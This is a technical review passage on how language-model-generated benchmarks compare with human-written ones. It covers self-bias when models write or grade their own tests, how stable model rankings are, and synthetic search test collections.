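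Most work on test items has addressed related questions rather than which model wrote an item. Wang and Prendergast (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, measured the similarity of 160 medical exam questions written by GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not try to identify which model wrote each one. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, paraphrased the generated items in a benchmark for moderation filters because they were concerned about model signatures in the text.

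Researchers could use the rebuilt versions of SNLI to test directly whether generators leave signatures in their text. They could train separate classifiers for entailments, neutral hypotheses and contradictions, each to identify which generator wrote a hypothesis. Because all the hypotheses given to a classifier would share a label, any pattern it learned would be a signature of the generator rather than a clue to the label. Researchers could then measure how accuracy grows when a classifier judges ten or a hundred hypotheses together.

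Even tracing every text to the model that wrote it would not show that stylistic signatures change any model's score. If a generator used curly apostrophes throughout, replacing them with straight ones would remove that clue to its identity but probably leave most models' answers unchanged. A test set could also be impossible to trace and still give away its answers, if every model that might have written it used the word "sleeping" to write contradictions. To find out whether a signature affects scores, researchers have to remove it, keep the items otherwise the same, and score the evaluated models on both versions.

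Armstrong's study includes a similar check for training data. In each of three rounds, a small Qwen model wrote 160 texts and then trained on 80 of them. In some runs he kept the texts that a classifier was least able to attribute to a known model, and in others the texts that were most predictable to a separate language model. The Qwen model became worse at predicting human-written text at nearly the same rate under both rules. The experiment gives no sign that choosing texts by their signature produced better training data, but with only five runs per rule, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

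## Measuring a model's advantage on tests it wrote itself

If a generator's habits affect any model's score, they most likely raise the generator's own. It may interpret its own wording more accurately than other models do, write questions on subjects it handles well, or make mistakes in the answer key that it repeats when it takes the test. Self-bias is the amount by which these effects inflate its score.

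Raw scores can't show self-bias. A model that gets 80% on its own test and 70% on a human-written one may have written an easier test, and a model that beats all its rivals on its own test may be the best model. To measure self-bias, researchers need to estimate how well the model would have done without it. One 2025 study bases this estimate on a human-written benchmark, and another bases it on tests written by rival models.

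### A human-written benchmark as the standard

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, start by dividing a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

Self-bias is the difference between two relative scores:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

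Suppose a model scores 72% on a test it wrote, and the reference models average 60%. Its relative score is 72/60, or 1.20. On a human-written test, it scores 55% and the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.10. With a relative score of 1.10 on its own test, it would have scored 66%, so its self-bias added 6 percentage points.

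Yuan and colleagues had seven models each write a mathematics test, for comparison with the human-written benchmark MATH, and a language-understanding test, for comparison with MMLU-Pro. The models, which also served as the reference group, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, these values would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

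The effect reappeared when the experiment added a commonsense task and drew generators and reference models at random from a larger pool. Self-bias averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 on the three tasks, and between 0.11 and 0.14 with a simpler method of generating the tests.

Contamination distorts the self-bias figures for individual models. A model that trained on MATH has an inflated relative score on that benchmark, so its self-bias looks too small and that of uncontaminated models looks too large. A statistical check flagged QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model for contamination in mathematics, and those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding. Contamination should not affect the averages of 0.103 and 0.058, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human benchmark must average exactly 1 regardless of which models trained on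 it.

Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out. Dividing by the reference average corrects for a test being easier for every model, but not for how widely it spreads their scores. Suppose a strong model scores 80% and a weak one 60% on a human-written test. The strong model then writes a hard test, on which it scores 60% and the weak model scores 36%. The weak model writes an easy test, on which it scores 87% and the strong model scores 95%. With these two as the reference group, the strong model's relative score rises from 1.14 on the human-written test to 1.25 on its own, and the weak model's rises from 0.86 to 0.96. Both show a self-bias of about 0.1, although the gap in their abilities did not change.

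These numbers are invented, but stronger models sometimes write harder tests. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote math problems for one another. Of the problems written by the two strongest newcomers, 27.6% were missed by at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. No model attempted its own problems, so the contest avoids self-bias but does not measure it.

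### Separating style, subject matter and wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues then estimated three possible sources of self-bias separately. For each source, they built a test in which the model had contributed only that element, and compared the model's relative score on that test with its relative score on the original human benchmark.

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
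|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | The model reworded the human questions, and the human answers stayed | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Question domain | The model's own questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong labels | The human questions, with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Sum of the three | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

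Wrong labels penalise better models. Suppose a generator writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the answers wrong. A flawless model would score 88% on this test, while the generator would score 100% if it repeated all its original answers. An error rate of 12% is realistic, since o3-mini marked 87.7% of the answers in the generated mathematics tests as correct.

Yuan and colleagues also prove, more generally, that models in a group agree with their own labels, on average, at least as often as with labels from the whole group. Suppose that model A answers a question with "4" 90% of the time and "5" otherwise, while model B answers "4" 30% of the time and "5" otherwise. Model A agrees with its own label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and B does so 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Each agrees with the other's label only 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The proof doesn't depend on which answer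 is correct, so a model can gain from labelling its own test just by being consistent.

The percentages in the table are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is a third larger than the measured self-bias in mathematics and about a fifth larger in language understanding. The parts need not add up to the measured self-bias because each comes from a different test. The wrong-label part may be too high, for example, if models make more mistakes on the human questions than on questions they write themselves. Another reason for caution about the exact split is that Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias slightly more by having other models reword the mathematics questions than by correcting the labels, although the correction left most of the wrong labels in place.

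The estimates for style and question domain have weaknesses too. Rewording a human question changes the vocabulary but mostly keeps the structure, so the style estimate misses any advantage from how a model structures its questions. For the question-domain estimate, paying people to reword and answer thousands of questions was impractical, so o3-mini did it instead. Its tendencies and mistakes affect the result, and they may resemble those of the two other OpenAI models in the study. Even so, the gap between the estimate for wrong labels and the other two is large. Differences in question difficulty also don't affect the wrong-label estimate, because every model labelled the same human questions.

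Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with about 6% of GPT-4's labels and 16% of Mistral's in the generated versions of SNLI. If each model repeated all those errors when taking its own test, GPT-4 would score about 6 points higher than a model that always gave the right answer, and Mistral about 16 points higher. The real gains would probably be smaller, because a model that wrote a hypothesis for the wrong label may still choose the right one when it later reads both sentences.

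### Rival models as the standard

For many tasks there is no answer key and no good human benchmark. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation from languages with little digital text, where both are scarce. They had each model write texts to translate and grade all the models' translations, then compared the model's ranking of itself with its rivals' ranking of it:

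self-bias = model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Rank 1 is best, so a negative value means that a model ranks itself higher than its rivals rank it. Yuan and colleagues use the opposite sign. Their units also differ, so the sizes of the two measures can't be compared.

The study covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, with 200 generated texts for each translation direction. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba (spoken mainly in Zambia), Aymara (the Andes), Luo (Kenya and Tanzania) and Kurdish:

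| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's average rank is 1.123 on its own benchmark. On the other two, its average ranks are 1.564 and 1.782, with a mean of 1.673. Its self-bias is the difference, 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550, or about half a place. The same calculation gives −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT-4.1. The ranks are all close to 1 because ties were common and tied translations shared the better rank.

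Each model came first on the benchmark it wrote, so the winner depended on which benchmark was used. Claude was the most extreme case, because it came last on both of its rivals' benchmarks.

This definition needs no human data, but it treats the rivals' grades as the truth. If GPT-4.1 grades Claude's translations too low, Claude will seem biased towards itself even if it grades fairly. With three models, each estimate relies on only two rivals. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their measure as relative self-preference rather than distance from a model's true quality.

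### Writing the test and grading it

A model that writes the texts can benefit from their style and subject matter, and if it also grades the translations, it can favour its own. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues ran one version in which the models wrote the texts but MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality, graded the translations. In another version, the models graded translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, an existing translation benchmark.

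| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the texts and grades the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Claude's self-bias was almost six times as large when it both wrote and graded as when it only wrote, while GPT-4.1's barely grew. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, and for all three models the combined bias was significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they graded human-written texts than when they did both jobs, so only Claude's results fit the pattern expected if the two effects added up. As Xu and colleagues note, the human-written texts differ from the generated ones in more than authorship, so comparing the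 combined bias with the bias from grading alone gives only rough evidence for or against compounding.

Still, only the top row bears on test writing, and it isn't zero. Wrong labels can't explain it, since there were no answer keys, and neither can a model's bias toward certain translations, since MetricX-QE did the grading. The remaining explanations are how the models wrote and what they wrote about.

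### Repetitive writing in less familiar languages

The effect depended heavily on the language in which the model wrote. These are the results for models that both wrote and graded:

| Translation direction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba to English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Aymara to English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| Luo to English | −0.30 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
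| Kurdish to English | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| English to Bemba | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| English to Aymara | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

When the models wrote in English, self-bias was never more than 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to how varied the models' writing is. All three write varied English, but in Bemba or Aymara each relies on a few patterns of its own, which it then handles better than the other two do.

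They tested this with a similarity measure called chrF@K. It builds on chrF, which scores the overlap between two texts in short sequences of characters, from 0 to 100. To compare model A with model B, they took each of A's texts, found the K texts by B that were most similar to it, and averaged those K scores. They then averaged over all N of A's texts:

chrF@K(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ (mean chrF between a text by A and its K closest texts by B)

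K was 5, so a text whose five closest matches score 40, 38, 36, 34 and 32 contributes their mean, 36, to the average. When A and B are the same model, the calculation doesn't compare a text with itself. Every text had its own topic, so a model that scores high against itself repeats itself across topics.

The table gives each model's similarity to its own texts, followed by its average similarity to those of the other two:

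| Language of the texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | 35.8 / 32.4 | 37.8 / 32.0 | 38.6 / 36.2 |
| English | 36.1 / 35.0 | 34.9 / 32.2 | 36.9 / 36.6 |

In Bemba, each model's texts were clearly more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. In English, this gap was less than half as large for all three models, but it didn't disappear, as expected given how easily classifiers recognise models from their English prose. Similarly, the three models used about the same proportion of distinct words in English but very different proportions in Bemba and Aymara, where all three were less varied than human writers.

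Some of the repetition was extreme. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini's translation of that text left out the repetition and ended with "carrying out various other activities".

Xu and colleagues suggest that models are better at repairing their own garbled texts, but the evidence is weak. Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 90.4% of Gemini's own garbled Aymara texts, compared with 94.2% for each of the other two models, a difference of about two texts. GPT-4.1 did worse than the other two models on its own garbled Aymara texts. Garbling also cannot explain Claude's self-bias, because Claude produced no garbled texts.

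There is better evidence that variety in general plays a role. With MetricX-QE as the metric, self-bias was smaller on the most varied quarter of each model's texts than on the least varied quarter. Choice of content may also matter. In the main experiment, the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, which could lead them to avoid content they would struggle to translate. These texts got better translation scores than texts written without a reference, especially for Gemini. Yet self-bias remained strong without the reference, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude on Bemba.

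The comparison between directions also has a weakness, because reversing the direction changes the language of both the source texts and the translations. The graders therefore judged Bemba in one case and English in the other. A grader that reads Bemba poorly may give noisier grades, which would hide any favouritism. With MetricX-QE as the grader, Gemini and GPT-4.1 still showed more self-bias when they wrote in Bemba and Aymara than in English, but Claude showed almost no difference (−0.09 against −0.08).

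Another problem is that favouritism is hard to detect in widely used languages, where every model does well. On translation from Chinese to English, the models gave nearly every translation close to full marks. The creator of each benchmark still scored highest on it, but on a scale from 1 to 6 the lead was only 0.002 points on Gemini's benchmark, 0.001 on GPT-4.1's and 0.049 on Claude's.

### Chat prompts

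To see whether the pattern extends beyond translation, Xu and colleagues had the same models write open-ended chat prompts and grade the replies. They report that self-bias was near zero for prompts in English and Korean and rose sharply in Bemba and Aymara. Their figures support this only in part:

| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
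| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Gemini and Claude fit the description of near-zero self-bias, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in all three languages. That is hard to call near zero, since it is as large as GPT-4.1's self-bias in translating from Bemba. Unfamiliarity with the language can't be the cause, because the bias didn't vary with the language. GPT-4.1 was also the most biased of the three when grading translations of human-written texts, so it may grade its own replies more favorably. A chat experiment with a separate grader would settle this.

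### When a generator's style matters

The two studies seem to disagree about how much style contributes to self-bias. It was the smallest source in Yuan and colleagues' tests, while Xu and colleagues attribute much of the bias to each model's characteristic way of writing. The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' questions had definite answers and a form that all seven models handle fluently, so unusual wording rarely stopped a model from solving one. In Bemba or Aymara, a model's texts can be so repetitive or garbled that the wording itself makes them difficult.

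The studies' findings are more consistent on the effect of judging. Answer keys and grades both determine what counts as a good answer, and a model that supplies either tends to favour answers like its own. This accounted for most of the advantage in Yuan and colleagues' study. In the translation study, it clearly accounted for the larger part of Claude's advantage, and all three models favoured their own output when they graded but had not written the texts.

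If this account is right, a model should gain little from having written a test when the test is in a familiar language and something other than the model checks the answers. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,800 code-completion tasks, comes close to those conditions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tasks, human reviewers rejected poor ones, and running the code determined whether an answer was right. In a regression that controlled for model, generator, programming language and task type, *DevBench* found no significant advantage for models from the generator's own company. Models also ranked very similarly on the three generators' tasks, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. *AutoBaxBuilder*, which also tests code by running it, found much the same result. But *DevBench* evaluated models newer than its generators, so it tested for an advantage within a model family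 rather than a model's advantage on tasks it wrote itself.

Another recent experiment compared four generators on tests that each had written. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), the models had to find flaws in short English texts, such as a sentence that was off topic or contradicted the rest. These are the percentages they got right:

| Test written by | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
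|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.7 | 44.3 | 47.4 | 43.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7 | 61.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 51.4 |

The four models averaged 57.9% on their own tests and 58.3% on the others'. None came first on its own test, and neither did any relative of the generator among the twelve models in the full experiment. (The paper also prints a bias index, but its values don't follow from these scores.)

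This result could hide a real advantage, because whenever a copy of the generator solved an item, the generator wrote a harder version. The finished tests therefore contain many items that the generator had already failed once. Models also can't always solve the problems they write. In *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which models set puzzles for each other, they often failed to solve their own.

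*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of authorship without that complication. Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing who had written them. With models' grades of their own answers excluded, models scored on average 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on the others. Individual models ranged from 0.41 points higher on their own questions (Gemini 3 Pro) to 0.47 points lower (Grok 4.1 Fast).

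The average across all twelve models is more informative than those extremes, because differences in question difficulty should largely cancel out. A model that writes easy questions will do well on them, but so will the other models, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. The questions also included many repeats and paraphrases. If several models wrote similar questions, any advantage from having written them would be smaller.

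In the same experiment, most of the models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did, even though the answers were anonymous. The peers' grades had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, while self-grades had a correlation of only 0.54.

A model can also favour solutions from other models in its family. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models set programming problems and graded one another's solutions out of 100. The three OpenAI models gave an average of 79.94 to solutions from their own family and 70.94 to the rest. The gap for the two DeepSeek models was 0.85. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of OpenAI's 9-point gap may reflect better solutions. Subtracting the gap in the scores that other companies' models gave the same two groups of solutions would show how much.

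Testing a search engine requires queries and judgements of which documents are relevant. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani and Ramineni, 2025) found bias in evaluations in which language models supplied the queries, the judgements or both.

The choice of generator matters less when the models under test differ widely in quality. Xu and colleagues also had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each benchmark three weaker open models on translation from Bemba. All three benchmarks ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third, although GPT-4.1's ranks for Qwen3 differed noticeably from the others'. This agreement covers only models that had not written any of the tests, and the benchmarks still differed on which of the three generators was best.

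## Generated and human-written versions of the same benchmark compared

A generated test can also give misleading scores for models that had no part in writing it. It may be easier than the human-written test it replaces, or it may rank models differently. Researchers can check for both problems by scoring the same models on generated and human-written versions of one benchmark.

If model A leads model B on the human-written version, the order reverses on the generated version only when:

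gain of B − gain of A > A's lead over B on the human-written version

Closely matched models therefore swap places most easily.

### Two reading tests rewritten with GPT-4 Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. In the original tests, people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages.

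CondaQA tests reasoning about negation. In one passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions in a fire, "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile", and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterward. An edited passage says the guitar burned too, which changes the answer. DROP tests quantitative reasoning, such as counting and subtraction. Its edited items include questions with an extra reasoning step.

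The instructions written for crowd workers worked poorly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones and refined them by hand, reading 16 outputs for each promising prompt. In the method that worked best, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, further model calls checked them against the guidelines, and the researchers kept the first question that passed. In final samples of at least 100 questions, one of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

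Sixteen researchers in language processing then compared generated items with human-written ones and chose whichever better met the guidelines. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of item | Preferred generated | Preferred human-written | Equally good | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| CondaQA edits that reword the negation | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
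| CondaQA edits that change what is negated | 12 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| DROP edits that add a reasoning step | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that people generally preferred the generated edits, but most of these differences are tiny. The preference looks stronger among items whose generated version both the rater and one of the researchers considered valid. Among those CondaQA questions, raters chose the generated version eight times and the human-written one three times. But this comparison favours GPT-4 Turbo because it drops pairs with an invalid generated item and keeps pairs with an invalid human-written one. It is safer to conclude that experts saw little difference in quality.

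### Scores on both versions

For the test of difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid. Three crowd workers answered each item, and it stayed in the test if at least two of them agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions on unedited passages and 66 unedited DROP questions. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlapping words:

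| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | Gain | DROP, human | DROP, generated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 3.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 14.3 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 10.7 | 74.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 0.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 5.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 | 17.9 |

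Every model scored higher on the generated versions. On DROP, the gains were large but similar across models, and the ranking stayed the same. Llama gained 6.2 points more than Qwen, for example, but had trailed it by 7.4. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last place to first and Llama fell from first to third. GPT-4o had trailed Llama by 11.2 points but gained 13.9 points more than Llama. Only four of the ten pairs of models were in the same order on both versions of CondaQA.

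Small samples could explain much of that disagreement. With 59 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and only about five questions separate the best model from the worst. (GPT-4o's score of 84.1% may come from a smaller set, because it matches 37 out of 44 but no whole number of questions out of 59.) If two models had true accuracies of 80% and 75% and their errors were independent, a 59-question test would rank them correctly about 74% of the time. Two such tests would agree on the ranking only about 62% of the time, even if people had written both.

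A stricter measure gives some further evidence that the reversal is real. It counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all three edited ones. Llama fell from first place on the human-written sets, with 51.2%, to last on the 44 generated ones, with 36.4%. GPT-4o rose from 37.2% to 47.7%. These sets share many questions with the main comparison, though, so they are not an independent test.

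On CondaQA, the three OpenAI models gained an average of 9.3 points and the other two gained 3.0, but on DROP the averages were nearly equal, at 20.7 and 21.0. Even the CondaQA result fits poorly with self-bias, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions but gained less than Qwen.

### Why the generated versions were easier

The selection of questions probably contributed to the difference in scores. The researchers removed generated questions on which people disagreed, and ambiguous questions tend to lower scores. The people who wrote DROP also had to write questions that an earlier reading model could not answer, but the questions from GPT-4 Turbo did not have to meet this requirement.

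The human-written DROP sample was also unusually hard. It contained questions that other researchers had chosen to edit for an earlier study. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. Gill and colleagues checked whether the sample was hard because more of its answers were numbers, which earn no partial credit, but found that numerical answers were even more common in the generated version. The 17 to 24 point gains therefore don't show that GPT-4 Turbo's questions are that much easier than typical DROP questions.

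CondaQA shows no such discrepancy, since scores on the sample were in line with those on the full development set. The generated CondaQA questions were simpler at least in length, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may also contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human writing, but they did not test either idea.

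### Good ratings and difficulty

Newer models can write much harder problems, but high ratings still don't reliably indicate difficulty. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 9,225 problems, mainly in mathematics and science, as training data. They asked two other models to rank sets of three problems by overall quality. Each set had one problem from GPT-5, one from Gemini 3 Pro and one from Humanity's Last Exam, a human-written test of advanced knowledge. The best problem in each set got 3 points and the worst got 1.

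| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

Both judges usually ranked the human-written problem last. Yet Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, solved 37.5% of the CHIMERA problems and only 7.3% of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The subject mixes differ, but the gap is very large. The judges considered clarity, depth of reasoning and whether a problem was well posed, so they could reasonably prefer an easier problem.

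The judges were not fully independent either. GPT-5 and o4-mini had screened the GPT-5 problems and kept only those whose answers both models accepted, so o4-mini was ranking problems it had helped select. This screening may also limit difficulty, because it can remove sound problems that either model fails to solve.

CHIMERA was still harder than earlier synthetic datasets. The same small model solved about 88% of the problems in three of them and 76% in a fourth. Generated problems are therefore not always easy, but builders have to measure their difficulty by testing models on them.

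Good ratings are also limited evidence for tests of behaviour, which have no correct answers. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write 154 datasets, many about how a model describes its own views and wishes. Crowd workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more than they did for the corresponding human-written datasets. The researchers released both model-written and human-written questions about risks from advanced AI, such as seeking power or resisting correction.

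In these tests, a label records which answer fits the behaviour being tested, and the score is how often a model chooses that answer. The two versions could give different scores even if every label were right. For example, the generated questions might offer power bluntly ("Would you like to control everyone?"), while the human-written ones offer it as a means to a good end. A model that refuses only blunt offers would then look safer on the generated version. Researchers would need to compare several models' scores on both versions, one behaviour at a time, to detect such a difference.

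### Rankings on different kinds of task

Whether a generated test preserves the order of models depends partly on the task. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six models generate versions of six datasets from a few real examples each. The same six models then took the real and generated tests. The researchers measured the difference in scores by squaring each model's difference between the two tests and averaging the squares:

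MSPD = (1/n) × Σ (score on real data − score on generated data)²

They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.94. These are the lowest and highest values across the six generators:

| Task | Dataset and measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | SNIPS, F1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
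| Recognising what a user wants | ATIS, F1 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | Headlines, Pearson | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Finding names in text | Literature, exact matches | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Finding names in text | Politics, exact matches | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Finding names in text | Politics, partial matches | 0.09 | 0.71 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that generated data works well for simple tasks and less well for complex ones. They attribute the weaker results on names to having to identify several pieces of text in each item. That is plausible, but three tasks are too few to separate complexity from other differences. On the Politics data, the ranking for identifying the type of each name was also much better preserved, with correlations from 0.60 to 1.00.

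A generated test can rank models in nearly the right order even when their scores are far off. On GPT-4o's version of ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, the MSPD for F1 was 0.11, a typical difference of about 33 points (the square root of 0.11), yet the rank correlation was 0.94. The reverse happened on GPT-4o mini's version of the Politics data, where the typical difference for partial matches was only about 10 points but the rank correlation was 0.09. If the models' real scores are close together, even small errors can change their order.

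The study also estimated self-bias, the advantage a model has on data it generated, after correcting for differences in difficulty. The average was only about 1 point out of 100. The paper reports that self-bias was larger in smaller models, but the evidence comes mainly from Mixtral-8x7B, whose self-bias averaged 6.1 points and was 22.3 on one dataset of tweets. The smaller Llama model did slightly worse on its own data, and GPT-4o had a larger advantage than GPT-4o mini.

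For question answering, *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.743 between models' accuracies on human-written questions and on questions from a group of generators. With a correlation of that size, many closely matched models could still rank in a different order on the two sets of questions.

### Agreement with human rankings of chatbots

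Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, compared generated tests with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people write prompts and vote on models' answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 prompts per language and graded the answers of up to 22 models. The researchers then counted how many pairs of models came out in the same order as in the Arena:

| Source of the ranking | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
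|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's prompts, graded by Claude | 86% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Arena users' prompts, graded by Claude | 90% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| Standard benchmarks, average score | 83% | 83% | 76% | 79% |
| Standard benchmarks, average rank | 89% | 85% | 73% | 82% |

The first two rows are the closest to a matched comparison, since the same model graded both sets of answers. The human-written prompts did better in three of the four languages, but they had an advantage because they came from the Arena. Machine translation of the original English prompts may have reduced that advantage in languages other than English.

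Claude's prompts also agreed with human votes better than the average score on standard benchmarks did in all four languages. Averaging the models' ranks on those benchmarks instead of their scores gave better agreement than Claude's prompts in English and Chinese, but worse agreement in French and Korean. Most of the standard benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they differ from the Arena in format as well as authorship. A generated test can agree better with human votes simply because its questions are the same kind as the Arena's.

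In a further experiment in English, Pombal and colleagues varied both the generator and the judge. With Claude as the judge, 197 of 231 pairs matched the Arena's order on prompts written by Claude, and 174 did on prompts written by Llama-3.3-70B. Changing the judge had a larger effect, with the number of matching pairs on Claude's prompts ranging from 162 to 197 across seven judges.

No generator was best for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B's grades ordered 189 pairs correctly when it had written the prompts and 180 when Claude had. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges may produce more grades in the required format when a model from their own family wrote the prompts.

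### Generated queries for testing search engines

A search engine's test collection combines queries with relevance labels. For *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues gave passages to GPT-4 and to a version of T5, a smaller language model, and asked for queries that each passage would answer. Expert assessors kept 18 of GPT-4's 49 queries and 13 of T5's 48. The researchers then ranked 31 search systems on the 31 queries kept and on 51 real ones.

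They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With human relevance labels on both sets of queries, tau was 0.82, so about 91% of the pairs were in the same order. With GPT-4's labels on the generated queries, it was 0.86. When the researchers treated only the passage each query was generated from as relevant, tau fell to 0.16. The queries were the same in all three cases, so a generated collection can fail because of its labels even when its queries are adequate. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, tested labels alone. On one measure, rankings of 15 systems based on several language models' labels had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking.

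Systems of every type scored higher on the generated queries than on the real ones. GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words and the real ones 5.8, and a longer query may state more precisely what the user wants. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found a similar difference in searches for scientific papers, where queries written directly by a language model were too specific and too formal.

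Studies disagree on whether such collections favour systems built on the model that generated them. Rahmani and colleagues found little or no bias towards systems based on GPT or T5. In a later study of the same data, Rahmani and Ramineni report that GPT-based systems tended to benefit from GPT-4's queries and labels. Their statistical model supports only part of this claim. Using GPT-4 as a judge added an estimated 0.032 to the scores of GPT-based systems on one measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1. The estimated gain of 0.018 on a second measure could easily be due to chance.

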